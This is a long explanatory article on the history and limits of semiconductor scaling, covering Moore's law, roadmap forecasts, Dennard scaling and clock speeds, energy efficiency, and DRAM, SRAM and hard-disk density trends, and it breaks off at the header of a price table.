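Many people in the industry say that Moore's law came true because firms planned for it. *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022), published by ASML, the company that makes EUV lithography machines, describes it as a prediction that soon became the industry's driving force. This is plausible because a new generation of chips needs lithography machines, resists and masks from different companies, all ready at about the same time. With a shared schedule, each supplier knows when to be ready, and a chipmaker that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule has a strong incentive not to fall behind. The Belgian research institute imec argues that no company could continue the trend alone.

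This explanation doesn't fit the early decades well. Moore told Mollick in an interview that he didn't think anyone had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. If firms had been working to its schedule, growth would have stayed fast until about 1980, but it slowed immediately.

Mollick gives more weight to competition from Japan. Until the late 1970s, if the few American firms making a new kind of chip were late, the whole generation was late. With the 64-kilobit DRAM, most American firms tried techniques they would need for the next generation and were delayed. Japanese firms improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Production costs fell quickly with volume, so latecomers had to match low prices while their own costs were still high. By 1983 Japanese firms had three-quarters of the world DRAM market.

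A firm that tried to move faster than the trend could therefore lose as badly as one that moved too slowly. This is strong evidence, but only about one product at one time, and planning could have mattered more later. Mollick lists the industry's roadmaps among the things that later reinforced the pace.

### More researchers and costlier machines

Keeping up the pace took a rapidly growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats the growth rate of chip density as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, and finds that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the same team's estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell about 6.8 percent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

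At that productivity, a workforce as large as that of the early 1970s would need about 36 years for a doubling that once took two. The true increase in effort is smaller if some researchers were working on things other than density, such as processor design. But even if only half of the increase went into density, each doubling would take nine times as many people as it did then.

Machines and factories became more expensive too. Moore recalled that a typical piece of factory equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel was founded in 1968. In 1995 he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years, a thousandfold rise in about 29 years. New factories cost more than $2 billion, and he expected a $3 billion one by 1998. Industry revenue couldn't keep growing at its existing rate, because the industry would then have made up 10 percent of the world economy by about 2025 and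 all of it by mid-century. Moore concluded that "financial realities" would control the pace.

That hasn't stopped the trend so far, partly because tool prices have risen more slowly than they once did. At the earlier rate, a tool would now cost several billion dollars. EUV machines cost more than $250 million each, according to DevX, about 21 times Moore's figure. The comparison is rough because it sets one of the most expensive machines in a modern factory against a typical tool of the 1990s. If anything, it understates the slowdown in prices.

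### Roadmaps the industry beat, then missed

The industry's roadmaps list target sizes for future chips and the year for each. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published national editions in the 1990s. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which covered the next 15 years, followed and lasted until about 2016. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) then replaced it.

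The editors marked a requirement in red when nobody knew how to meet it, and engineers called a solid block of red the "red brick wall". The microelectronics researcher James Meindl, quoted in SpaceNews, considered the wall serious even five years ahead, but he said that this had generally been the case and that the industry had always relied on inventions nobody could predict.

In the 1990s the roadmaps were too cautious. The 1994 edition forecast 0.18 µm chips for 2001 and 0.07 µm chips for 2010. Intel was selling 0.18 µm processors in 1999, two years early, and "65 nm" ones in late 2005, almost five years early. But part of the second lead was only in the "65 nm" name. If the distance between wires shrank at the usual 13 percent a year to reach Intel's 2011 figure, half that distance was 70 nm in about 2007. By that measure the industry was three years early.

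Recent roadmaps have been too optimistic. An earlier IRDS edition forecast wiring with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nm for 2028, and a later edition moved it to 2033. Imec's date for the "0.2 nm" node has also slipped, from 2039 in PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until 2039* to around 2041 in the 2026 edition of Imec's roadmap.

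The IRDS slip is partly due to a change of plan. Chipmakers have started moving power wires to the back of the chip, which frees space on the front without shrinking anything. Half-pitch forecasts leave out that gain, just as clock-speed forecasts would leave out extra cores. Transistor density is a fairer test because it includes gains from any method.

Node names are no help in measuring density, because their numbers still fall by about 30 percent each generation whatever happens to the chip. Imec's sequence therefore runs from N2, or "2 nm", through A14, A10, A7 and A5 to A3, or "0.3 nm", where A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports the date for A3. The physical sizes change much less, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap*:

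| | N2 (2026) | A3 (2038) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node name, read as a length | 2 nm | 0.3 nm | 6.7-fold |
| Distance from gate to gate | 48 nm | 39 nm | 1.2-fold |
| Distance from wire to wire | 22 nm | 12–16 nm | 1.4- to 1.8-fold |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 132 nm | 50 nm | 2.6-fold |

The width of a logic cell depends mainly on the distance between gates, so multiplying that distance by the cell's height gives a rough measure of its area. Under imec's plan, this area falls from 6,336 to 1,950 square nanometres in 12 years, a factor of 3.2. Logic density would therefore double about every seven years, even if the plan goes perfectly. If the node names were real lengths, density would increase 44-fold.

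Most of the planned gain comes from shorter cells, which designers will achieve partly by stacking one transistor on top of another from the early 2030s. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) reports that imec expects the distance between gates to reach fundamental limits after the A10 node, around 2030. Imec also plans to stack whole layers of circuits, which could add more transistors per package than these figures show.

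The names also make newer forecasts of a limit hard to check. In 2020 the Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* predicted that quantum tunnelling would probably make features under 5 nm impossible. "3 nm" chips have since gone on sale, but they don't refute the prediction, because their gates and wires are spaced far more than 3 nm apart.

### "It has been declared dead before"

The failed forecasts of an end to Moore's law are good evidence against arguments that calculate where today's design must stop improving. Anyone making such an argument now should explain why engineers won't change the design again. But the failures don't show that there is no limit, though people often cite them to dismiss new warnings. Chipmakers' success in printing lines finer than 1.4 µm doesn't show that they can print lines narrower than an atom.

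The list of false alarms also leaves out the warnings that were right. Moore said in 1975 that engineers had nearly run out of clever ways to pack components, and growth did slow. Heat did stop the rise in clock speeds. Both limits lasted, but people remember them as changes in the trend rather than as the end that had been predicted.

The size of atoms limits how far the parts on a flat chip can shrink. Wires on the newest chips are 22 nm apart, and the pattern of atoms in a silicon crystal repeats every 0.54 nm. Even if engineers could fit one wire into each repeat, they would fit only about 41 times as many in each direction, or 1,600 to 1,700 times as many parts in the same area. That is fewer than 11 doublings, which would take about 21 years at the two-year rate. Stacking transistors in layers avoids this limit, but each extra layer usually needs more manufacturing steps, so stacking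 won't cut the cost of a transistor as shrinking did unless factories can make many layers at once.

Forecasters who expected the trend to change form did better than those who expected it to stop. In 2008, SPIE's *Fab Future* predicted that Moore's law would continue for at least another eight to ten years "in a different form", with less of the progress coming from lithography. imec's current plans are close to that forecast.

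Current warnings also rest on different evidence. In 1978 and 2002, transistors were still shrinking on schedule, and forecasters were predicting a break that nobody had yet seen. Today the slowdown is visible in roadmaps that are running late and in plans that have logic density taking seven years to double. *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) says that improvements in scaling, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite massive research. Even imec, whose work depends on continued progress, concedes in *Is Moore's law dead?* that the end of the law "in its classic sense may be near".

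## Why did processors stop getting faster while transistor counts kept rising?

Until about 2005, smaller transistors also ran on lower voltages, so chipmakers could fit more of them on a chip and switch them faster without overheating it. Then the voltage stopped falling at around one volt. Transistors kept shrinking, but raising the clock speed at the old pace would have produced more heat than a cooler could remove. Forecasts from Intel and in the industry's roadmap had put clock speeds at 10 to 30 GHz in 2010. The processors Intel sold that year ran at about 3 GHz, and current desktop chips reach about 5.5 GHz.

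### How shrinking kept the heat constant

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, gave the rule for shrinking a transistor so that it still works. Engineers divide every voltage and every length, including the thickness of the insulator under the gate, by a factor k, and multiply the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by k. The electric field, which is voltage divided by length, stays the same, so electrons move as fast as before and the insulator is under no more electrical stress. The extra impurities stop the depletion zones around the source and the drain from meeting in the shorter channel.

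The effect on heat follows in five steps:

1. The gate and the channel below it form a capacitor. Its capacitance C is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k.
2. The current I is proportional to (width / length) × (V − Vt)² / thickness. Here V is the supply voltage and Vt is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. The ratio of width to length doesn't change, the thinner insulator multiplies the current by k, and the lower voltages divide it by k². The current therefore falls by k.
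3. To switch the next transistor, the current has to move a charge of C × V, which takes a time of C × V / I. This delay falls by k, so the clock can run k times faster.
4. The power each transistor uses is V × I, which falls by k².
5. The same area holds k² times as many transistors, each using 1/k² of the power, so power per area stays constant.

One generation of chips usually meant a k of about 1.4:

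| Quantity | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per area | k² | 1.96 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1.00 |

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5 by comparing transistors with insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two sets of measurements nearly coincided, though the researchers thought the exact match in current was partly luck.

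### Why the voltage stopped falling

One property didn't scale, as Dennard and colleagues acknowledged. A transistor leaks a little even when it is off, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the closed channel. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially with voltage, so the leakage is roughly proportional to

10^(−Vt/S),

where S is the drop in gate voltage that cuts the current tenfold. S depends on temperature and hardly at all on size. At room temperature it can't be below about 0.06 volts in an ordinary transistor, and 0.1 volts is a realistic value.

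The large transistor of 1974 had a threshold of about 2 volts, so a fivefold reduction left 0.4 volts. A second fivefold reduction would leave only 0.08 volts. With S at 0.1 volts, each transistor would then leak about 1,600 times as much (10^3.2), and the same area would hold 25 times as many transistors. Cooling the chip to a fifth of its absolute temperature would lower S in proportion, but a chip designed for room temperature would then have to run at about −213 °C.

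Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold voltage. Lowering only the supply voltage doesn't work well either, because the current depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. Suppose a transistor has a 1-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, and engineers shrink it by a factor of 1.4. If both voltages fall by the same factor, it gets 1.4 times faster. If only the supply falls, to 0.71 volts, the formulas above make it about 4 percent slower. So supply voltages stalled as well. In December 2005 Intel described 0.5 volts as roughly half the voltage used by transistors in chips of the time.

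Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to C × V², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. At a fixed voltage, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 cuts this energy only 1.4-fold, while the same area holds twice as many transistors. Heat per area then rises 1.4-fold if the clock speed stays the same, and roughly doubles if the clock speed also rises 1.4-fold. Three generations with rising clock speeds would multiply the heat by about 7.5. In practice, voltages still fell slowly. A cut of about 15 percent per generation is enough to hold the heat steady at a constant clock speed, and would also double the number of switchings per unit of energy, as later generations did.

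Transistor counts kept doubling for years after Dennard scaling ended because chipmakers stopped raising the clock speed and used many of the new transistors for cache, which needs about a tenth of the power of logic. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding more and more transistors would eventually melt the chip. That is true if they all keep switching as often as before at the same voltage.

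### The forecasts of 10 GHz and more

In 1989 Intel forecast that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 MHz. The Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million transistors but ran at up to 1.5 GHz. Gelsinger (2001), then in charge of processor architecture at Intel, concluded in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, presented at a conference, that the company had clearly underestimated what was possible. He forecast that processors in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second.

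The growth Gelsinger was extrapolating had been much faster than Dennard scaling predicted. Over the 1990s, features shrank from 1.0 to 0.18 micrometres, which should have made clocks 5.6 times faster, but they became 50 times faster. Gelsinger credited about 13-fold to manufacturing and fourfold to design changes such as longer pipelines, which split each instruction into more and shorter steps. Chipmakers had also kept voltages higher than Dennard scaling prescribes, which makes transistors faster but hotter. So part of the trend came from letting chips heat up, which couldn't continue for long.

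Many others expected similar speeds. Bekker's *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (2000) reported that Intel was aiming for 10 GHz at less than one volt within five to ten years. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* described 8 to 10 GHz as realistic within five years, since Intel's previous design had sped up almost ninefold over its life. In June, Intel (2001) announced that it would build processors approaching 20 GHz in about 2007. The industry's roadmap, ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), gave a more cautious forecast for 2010 but projected rising clock speeds through 2016.

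| Forecast | For | Clock speed | Compared with what Intel sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekker, on Intel's plans, December 2000 | 2005–2010 | 10 GHz | 3 times the speed of 2010 |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 2010 | 20–30 GHz | 7 to 10 times the speed of 2010 |
| Intel, June 2001 | about 2007 | almost 20 GHz | over 6 times the speed of 2010 |
| ITRS, 2001 | 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 4 times the speed of 2010 |
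| ITRS, 2001 | 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 5 times the speed of 2026 |

The figure for 2010 comes from an Intel fact sheet, *32nm Fun Facts*, which describes the company's 32 nm processors as over 4,000 times as fast as the 4004. The 4004's clock ran at up to 740 kHz, according to *CPU DB*, so that works out to about 3 GHz. A few IBM server processors of the time ran at about 5 GHz, still less than half the roadmap's figure.

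Speeds have risen only slowly since. Tom's Hardware lists maximum clock speeds of 5.5 and 5.7 GHz for current desktop chips from Intel and AMD, both below the 6.7 GHz the roadmap gave for 2007. Going from 3 to 5.5 GHz in 16 years is a doubling about every 18 years. That rate overstates the gain, because modern chips reach their maximum only in bursts. Compared with the 300 MHz Pentium II of 1997, the current Intel chip has about 2,400 times as many transistors but a clock only 18 times as fast.

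The roadmap's numbers were also used outside the industry. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's website, took its values for 2001 to 2016 from the roadmap's 2002 update, so more than a third of what looked like a 40-year record was a forecast.

Intel's engineers knew that heat was a problem. In the same talk, Gelsinger calculated that continuing the trends would require "prohibitively large" amounts of power. *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (The Register, 2001) reports his warning that, without a change in design, chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface by 2015. In November, Intel (2001) called power and heat the biggest issues of the decade, but still aimed for ten times the speed with no increase in power. *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*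 (LaPedus, 2003) reports that the company was still pursuing 10 to 20 GHz in February 2003. One of its remedies was "sleep transistors", which cut off idle parts of a chip. Intel expected them to reduce leakage at least tenfold, but total power by only 10 to 20 percent.

The roadmap's clock speed forecasts depended on its voltage forecasts. It forecast that the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.6 in 2010 and 0.4 in 2016, and it allowed a fast processor 218 watts in 2010 and 288 in 2016. Switching power rises with the square of the voltage. If the voltage had stayed at 1 volt, a chip designed to use the full allowance at the forecast voltage would have needed about 600 watts in 2010 and 1,800 in 2016, on a piece of silicon less than two centimetres across.

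*Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, argues that engineers had understood the leakage problem for decades but couldn't tell whether someone would find a way around it. The record supports this. Engineers did solve one kind of leakage, tunnelling through the gate insulator. Intel reported in November 2001 that a new material had cut it more than 10,000-fold, and adopted a material of that kind in 2007. But leakage below the threshold voltage depends on temperature, and no change of insulator removes it. The clock-speed forecasters overestimated what engineers could change, while people who predicted the end of Moore's law had underestimated it.

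### More cores, then specialised chips

In his talk, Gelsinger predicted chip design much more accurately than clock speed. He cited Pollack's rule, an observation by his colleague Fred Pollack that a processor's performance grows only with the square root of its area. Doubling a processor's area therefore makes it about 1.4 times faster, while two processors of the original size can do up to twice the work in the same total area. He also suggested special-purpose hardware and more cache.

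Extra cores also make better use of limited power. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two and runs both at 80 percent of the original voltage and clock speed. Power is proportional to voltage squared times clock speed, so the pair uses 2 × 0.8³ = 1.02 times as much power as the single core, but it can do 1.6 times the work. By January 2007, Intel was advertising an "era of multi-core computing" (Intel 2007). AMD's largest server processor of 2024 has 192 cores and a base clock of 2.25 GHz, which is lower than the clock speed of a desktop Pentium 4 from 2002.

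Graphics processors took this further, with hundreds and later thousands of simple arithmetic units. Nvidia's GTX 480 of 2010 had 480 units running at 1.4 GHz. Each could do a multiplication and an addition per cycle, for a total of 1.3 trillion FLOP/s. So a chip reached the trillion operations per second that Gelsinger had forecast for 2010, at less than a tenth of the clock speed he had predicted.

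AI chips also gain speed by using less precise numbers. The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits. An ordinary 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and the usual 16-bit format has 11, so the 16-bit multiplier is almost five times smaller. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has a peak speed of 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and nearly 2,000 trillion in the 8-bit arithmetic of its matrix units. A trend line that joins older 32-bit figures to newer 8-bit ones will show a jump that has little to do with smaller transistors.

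A faster clock used to speed up almost any program that wasn't waiting for memory. Extra cores speed up only the work that a program can divide. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967, and the formula now called Amdahl's law is

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n),

where p is the share of the running time that the program can divide among n processors. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one core, and 95 of those seconds are divisible. On 192 cores it takes 5 + 95/192 = 5.5 seconds, so it runs 18 times faster. Even with unlimited cores it would still take 5 seconds, a gain of 20.

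The law limits speedup less when people use extra processors to tackle bigger problems, because the divisible part often grows while the rest stays about the same. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and thousands of units can each work out a different part of the result. This is a large part of why AI kept benefiting from new chips while word processors and most other office software gained little. Both kinds of program also lose time waiting for data from memory, whose speed has improved more slowly than that of processors.

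### How many operations per joule?

Koomey's law is the observation that the number of computations per unit of energy doubles at a steady rate. Koomey estimated in 2017 that the doubling time had lengthened from 1.6 to 2.6 years around 2000. Over the 26 years to 2026, the slower rate gives 10 doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, compared with about 78,000-fold at the old rate.

Both rates are close to those expected from the physics of transistors. Under Dennard scaling, the energy per switching, C × V², falls by a factor of k³, or 2.7, each generation. With a generation every two to three years, efficiency doubles every 1.4 to 2.1 years. Once the gain fell to twofold per generation, the doubling time became two to three years. But Dennard scaling can't be the whole explanation, because Koomey's trend goes back to the vacuum-tube computers of the 1940s.

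The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) is more pessimistic, reporting that the cost and energy advantages of shrinking have "nearly stopped". The two accounts are compatible if much of the gain in efficiency now comes from better design. Koomey sees room for improvement both in the upper layers of computing, such as software, and in still smaller switches, but he expects these improvements to require changes in organisation and business models as well as technology.

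Companies have meanwhile added computing power by buying more chips and electricity. *How far can we push computing?*, an October 2026 survey of these slowing trends in MIT Technology Review, treats the data-centre boom as the clearest sign of the stall. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), six of the largest operators are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice their record spending in 2025.

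### How far away is the Landauer limit?

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. According to the MIT Technology Review survey, today's chips are within a factor of a million of this minimum. A millionfold improvement would take about 20 doublings of energy efficiency, or about 52 years at the slower Koomey rate.

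Ordinary circuits will reach their limit sooner, because they would make constant errors if they switched with so little energy. In MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), the researcher puts the practical limit at 40 to 100 kT per switch, depending on how reliable the computer has to be. The chance that heat causes an error is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy used. A chip that switches 10²⁰ times a second would make about 400 errors a second at 40 kT and practically none at 100 kT. With a floor of 100 kT, at most 13 doublings remain, or about 33 years' worth.

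DeBenedictis estimated that the last column of the then-current industry roadmap implied about 50,000 kT per operation, including the energy to drive typical wires. That is 500 times the upper end of his practical limit.

The gap looks much larger for a whole arithmetic operation. An H100 uses up to 700 watts and can do about 990 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s, so each FLOP takes at least 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 250 million times the Landauer limit. One FLOP involves many switching events, and the chip also spends energy on moving data. Estimates of the remaining room for improvement therefore depend on whether they are made per bit or per FLOP.

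Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate does this because it turns two bits into one, so the inputs can't always be recovered from the output. Reversible logic keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can use less energy than kT ln 2 per operation. To do so, it has to run slowly, and it needs extra circuitry to hold the intermediate results.

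## How well did forecasts for memory and storage hold?

Forecasts for memory and storage held for decades, then failed by wider margins than those for transistor counts. The capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple about every three years, but DRAM density now takes about ten years to double. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. In 2020, $40 bought about a fortieth of the hard disk capacity that a well-known forecast had predicted. Because of a shortage, a gigabyte of DRAM cost about five times as much in late 2026 as it did in 2016. Arithmetic speed meanwhile kept rising, so AI processors often sit idle waiting for data.

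### A capacitor that has to hold its charge

To write a bit, a DRAM chip turns on a cell's transistor, letting charge flow into or out of the capacitor through a wire called the bitline. To read the bit, the chip turns the transistor on again and the charge spreads along the bitline. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the capacitor at 6 to 7 femtofarads, or about 40,000 electrons when full, and the bitline at more than 30 femtofarads. Reading therefore reduces the cell's voltage to less than a fifth of its original level. A circuit called a sense amplifier compares the bitline with an idle neighbouring one, amplifies the small difference and writes the full value back to the cell.

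Robert Dennard, after whom Dennard scaling is named, invented this cell at IBM in 1967. Early chips used three transistors per bit instead, because nobody could read such a small charge. Karl Stein of Siemens developed a suitable sense amplifier in 1971, but Siemens did nothing with it. Robert Proebsting of the chipmaker Mostek reinvented it, and by 1977 Mostek's 16-kilobit chip led the market.

For the next two decades DRAM grew faster than logic. Its capacity doubled about every 18 months, or grew about a hundredfold per decade. A DRAM chip is mostly one memory cell repeated many times, so any improvement to the cell improved nearly the whole chip. Engineers also built each cell's capacitor vertically, which let them shrink its footprint without losing much charge.

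If the capacity of memory chips had kept quadrupling every three years, the 16-kilobit chip of 1976 would have led to a 16-gigabit chip in 2006. Makers first sold 16-gigabit chips in high volume around 2016, ten years late, and these were still the most common kind in 2024. By then the old trend would have led to 64 terabits per chip, about 4,000 times as much.

Growth in DRAM chip capacity began to slow around 2000. Patel, Shahroodi and colleagues collected 58 datasheets from 19 manufacturers for *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) and found that the growth factor fell from 0.341 a year in 1970–2000 to 0.278 in 2000–2020. If these are exponents of a continuous curve, which seems likely, the doubling time rose from 2.0 to 2.5 years. *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* (2020) reports that the capacity of the most common chips grew 128-fold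 between 1999 and 2017, or one doubling every 2.6 years. Most of the slowdown came late in that period. SemiAnalysis found that density doubled only once in the decade to 2024.

The capacitor's shape explains much of this. Its capacitance is proportional to its surface area divided by the thickness of its insulator. In a tall, thin cylinder of diameter d and height h, nearly all the surface is the side wall, whose area is π × d × h. Halving the cell's footprint multiplies d by 0.71, so h has to grow 1.4-fold to keep the same capacitance, and the ratio of height to width doubles. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) says that the depth itself must double, which is more than a plain cylinder needs, but the difficulty is the same. After five halvings, a capacitor that started three times as tall as it was wide would be almost 100 times as tall as it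 was wide.

Chipmakers avoided some of this by storing less charge. The 2017 work put the necessary capacitance at about 25 femtofarads, roughly four times the figure SemiAnalysis gives. A fourfold reduction avoids two doublings of the height-to-width ratio, but the ratio is still approaching 100 to 1. Factories have to etch a straight hole about 1,000 nm deep and only tens of nanometres wide, then coat its walls with several flawless layers, each a few nanometres thick. A smaller charge is also harder to detect, and the sense amplifiers that detect it become less reliable as they shrink with the cells.

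The industry's roadmap underestimated how much this would slow growth. *Architectural Techniques* reports that the roadmap projected a new DRAM generation every three years, each doubling the capacity of a memory module. That would be tenfold growth per decade, five times the actual increase in density.

Shrinking DRAM cells no longer saves much money either. Dayo, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Future of Memory* that newer processes still make the cells smaller, but etching the capacitors is so expensive that the cost per cell doesn't fall. Moore's law faces the same problem when a chip has twice the transistors but costs twice as much.

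DRAM makers can improve the flat layout one more time. Today's cell occupies 6F², where F is the width of a line. The smallest possible flat cell is 4F², because it needs a line and a space in each direction. Switching to it would fit up to 50 percent more cells in the same area, but would require a vertical transistor under each capacitor. After that, further growth would have to come from narrower lines or from building cells in layers. Dayo and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what layered DRAM will cost.

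### SRAM cells that barely shrink

SRAM uses ordinary transistors, so people expected it to shrink along with logic, halving in area at each process node. *SOT-MRAM Bitcell Scaling with BEOL Read Selectors* (2025) puts the smallest cell in production at 0.021 square micrometres, on TSMC's "3 nm" process. TSMC and Intel both claim about 38 megabits per square millimetre for their next generation, a little under 20 percent more than before, whereas halving the cell area would have doubled the density. *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (2026) also describes cell area scaling as flattening out towards "2 nm".

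An SRAM cell stores its bit in two small circuits, called inverters, that keep each other in the same state. Unless the two are closely matched, the cell can lose its bit when the processor reads it. Random differences between transistors grow as the transistors shrink, because each one contains fewer atoms. Logic circuits tolerate these differences much better because each stage restores the signal to a full 0 or 1.

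The slowdown matters for processors because cache takes up so much of their area. Suppose cache covers half of a chip, and a new process doubles the density of logic but raises that of SRAM by only 20 percent. The logic then needs 0.25 of the original chip area and the cache 0.42, for a total of 0.67. The chip becomes 1.5 times as dense instead of twice as dense, and cache now covers 62 percent of it.

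SRAM costs about 100 times as much per byte as DRAM, but designers can't easily switch because DRAM is much slower. Some processors therefore carry extra cache on a second piece of silicon stacked on the first. The 2026 SRAM design moves two of each cell's six transistors into the wiring layers. Both methods fit more memory over the same area, but they add manufacturing steps, so they improve capacity more than cost.

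### Kryder's law and the 40-terabyte drive

A hard disk stores bits by magnetising tiny regions of a spinning platter. Kryder's law is the observation that the number of bits per square inch grows exponentially. It is named after Mark Kryder, whom Scientific American profiled in *Kryder's Law* in 2005, when he was chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate. By then, density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to about 100 billion, a 50-million-fold increase, or one doubling every 1.9 years.

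The article's main example of disk growth was a thousandfold increase within 15 years. That is a doubling every 18 months, the same rate the article called "a snail's pace" compared with disks. Other versions of Kryder's law were faster. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* (2008) described it as a thousandfold increase every 10.5 years, or a doubling every 13 months, and reported that experts thought this rate impossible with the technology of the time.

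The growth rate had changed several times. APS News' *Researchers Explore Alternatives for Future Data Storage* (1995) gave it as about 60 percent a year, and Grochowski (2003), at IBM, put it at essentially 100 percent. Growth sped up when makers adopted new kinds of read heads and recording surfaces. A forecaster who extrapolated from around 2000 therefore started from an unusually fast period.

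Heat sets the limit on density. Each magnetic grain on a platter has an energy barrier K × V that keeps it from flipping, where V is its volume and K depends on the material. The average time before heat flips it is roughly

10⁻⁹ seconds × e^(KV/kT),

where kT is the thermal energy that also appears in Landauer's limit. If KV is 60 times kT, the grain keeps its direction for billions of years. If engineers halve its volume, it lasts about three hours. A material with a higher K is more stable, but the head needs a stronger magnetic field to write on it. Kryder's team planned to get around this by heating the spot briefly during writing. Drives that work this way reached volume production only in the 2020s.

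Kryder's own forecasts went from too cautious to far too optimistic:

| Forecast | For | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder, 1995 | 2001 | 10 gigabits per square inch | about 17 |
| Kryder, 2005 | about 2011 | 1,000 gigabits per square inch | 744 |
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | 2020 | 40 TB on two 2.5-inch platters | 2 TB |
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | 2020 | 40 TB for $40 | 1 TB for $40 |

The 17-gigabit figure is an estimate, calculated backward from Grochowski's data by assuming a doubling every year. The 744-gigabit figure comes from Advanced Television's *Hard drive densities doubling by 2016* (2012). Against that figure, Kryder's 2005 forecast was only about a third too high.

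The forecast for 2020 was much less accurate. Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives—What Comes Next?*, compared disks with 13 technologies that might replace them. They assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40 percent a year, and concluded that a drive with two 2.5-inch platters would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40. At that rate, capacity grows 40-fold in 11 years, so they must have started from a drive of about one terabyte. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), a news report on the study, gave the capacity as "more than 14 TB", but the study's abstract gives 40.

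*Seagate Introduces BarraCuda 2.5" Mobile Hard Drives*, a 2016 AnandTech article, describes a two-platter drive that held 2 terabytes. If that was still the largest of its kind in 2020, the forecast was 20 times too high, or nine years early at the assumed rate of growth. Even physically larger drives fell short of the forecast. *Storage prices have sort of stopped dropping*, a blog post with shop prices from December 2020, lists an 18-terabyte drive as the largest on sale. It used 3.5-inch platters, cost about $645 and held less than half of what Kryder and Kim had expected from the small drive.

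At those prices, $40 bought at most 1 terabyte. That comparison is a little unfair to the forecast, because the cheapest drives cost nearly the same whatever their capacity, and larger drives cost less per gigabyte. The lowest price in the post is 1.9 cents a gigabyte, from mid-2019. At that price, $40 would have bought about 2 terabytes, so the forecast was 19 times too optimistic even by the most favorable measure.

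Growth in disk density slowed sharply soon after the forecast. In their presentation *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, the IBM researchers Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn found that it had averaged 14 percent a year over eight years and was still slowing. Floods in Thailand damaged disk factories in 2011 and raised prices into 2013, but costs had already begun to fall more slowly in 2010. Backblaze, a large buyer of drives, paid 11.4 cents a gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in November 2022, according to its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*. Its cost per gigabyte fell about 14 percent a year, half the 29 percent that would result if density grew 40 percent a year and the price per drive stayed constant.

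Kryder and Kim's ranking of the technologies held up better than their numbers. They expected disks to remain cheaper per terabyte than any rival in 2020, and disks still cost several times less than flash, but not for the reason they gave. They expected flash to reach its technical limits before 2020. Instead, the IBM researchers found its density still growing by 33 percent a year, with no sign of slowing, after makers started stacking flash cells in layers. Disks stayed cheaper only because they had started with a nearly tenfold price advantage.

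### The price of a gigabyte

During DRAM's best years, its price per bit fell about 1,000-fold in 20 years, or about 32-fold per decade, according to a chart that SemiAnalysis reproduces. The prices below, which are not adjusted for inflation, show how different the period since 2010 has been. They cover different products, so differences of less than a factor of two mean little.

| Date | Price per gigabyte | Product |
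|---|---|---|
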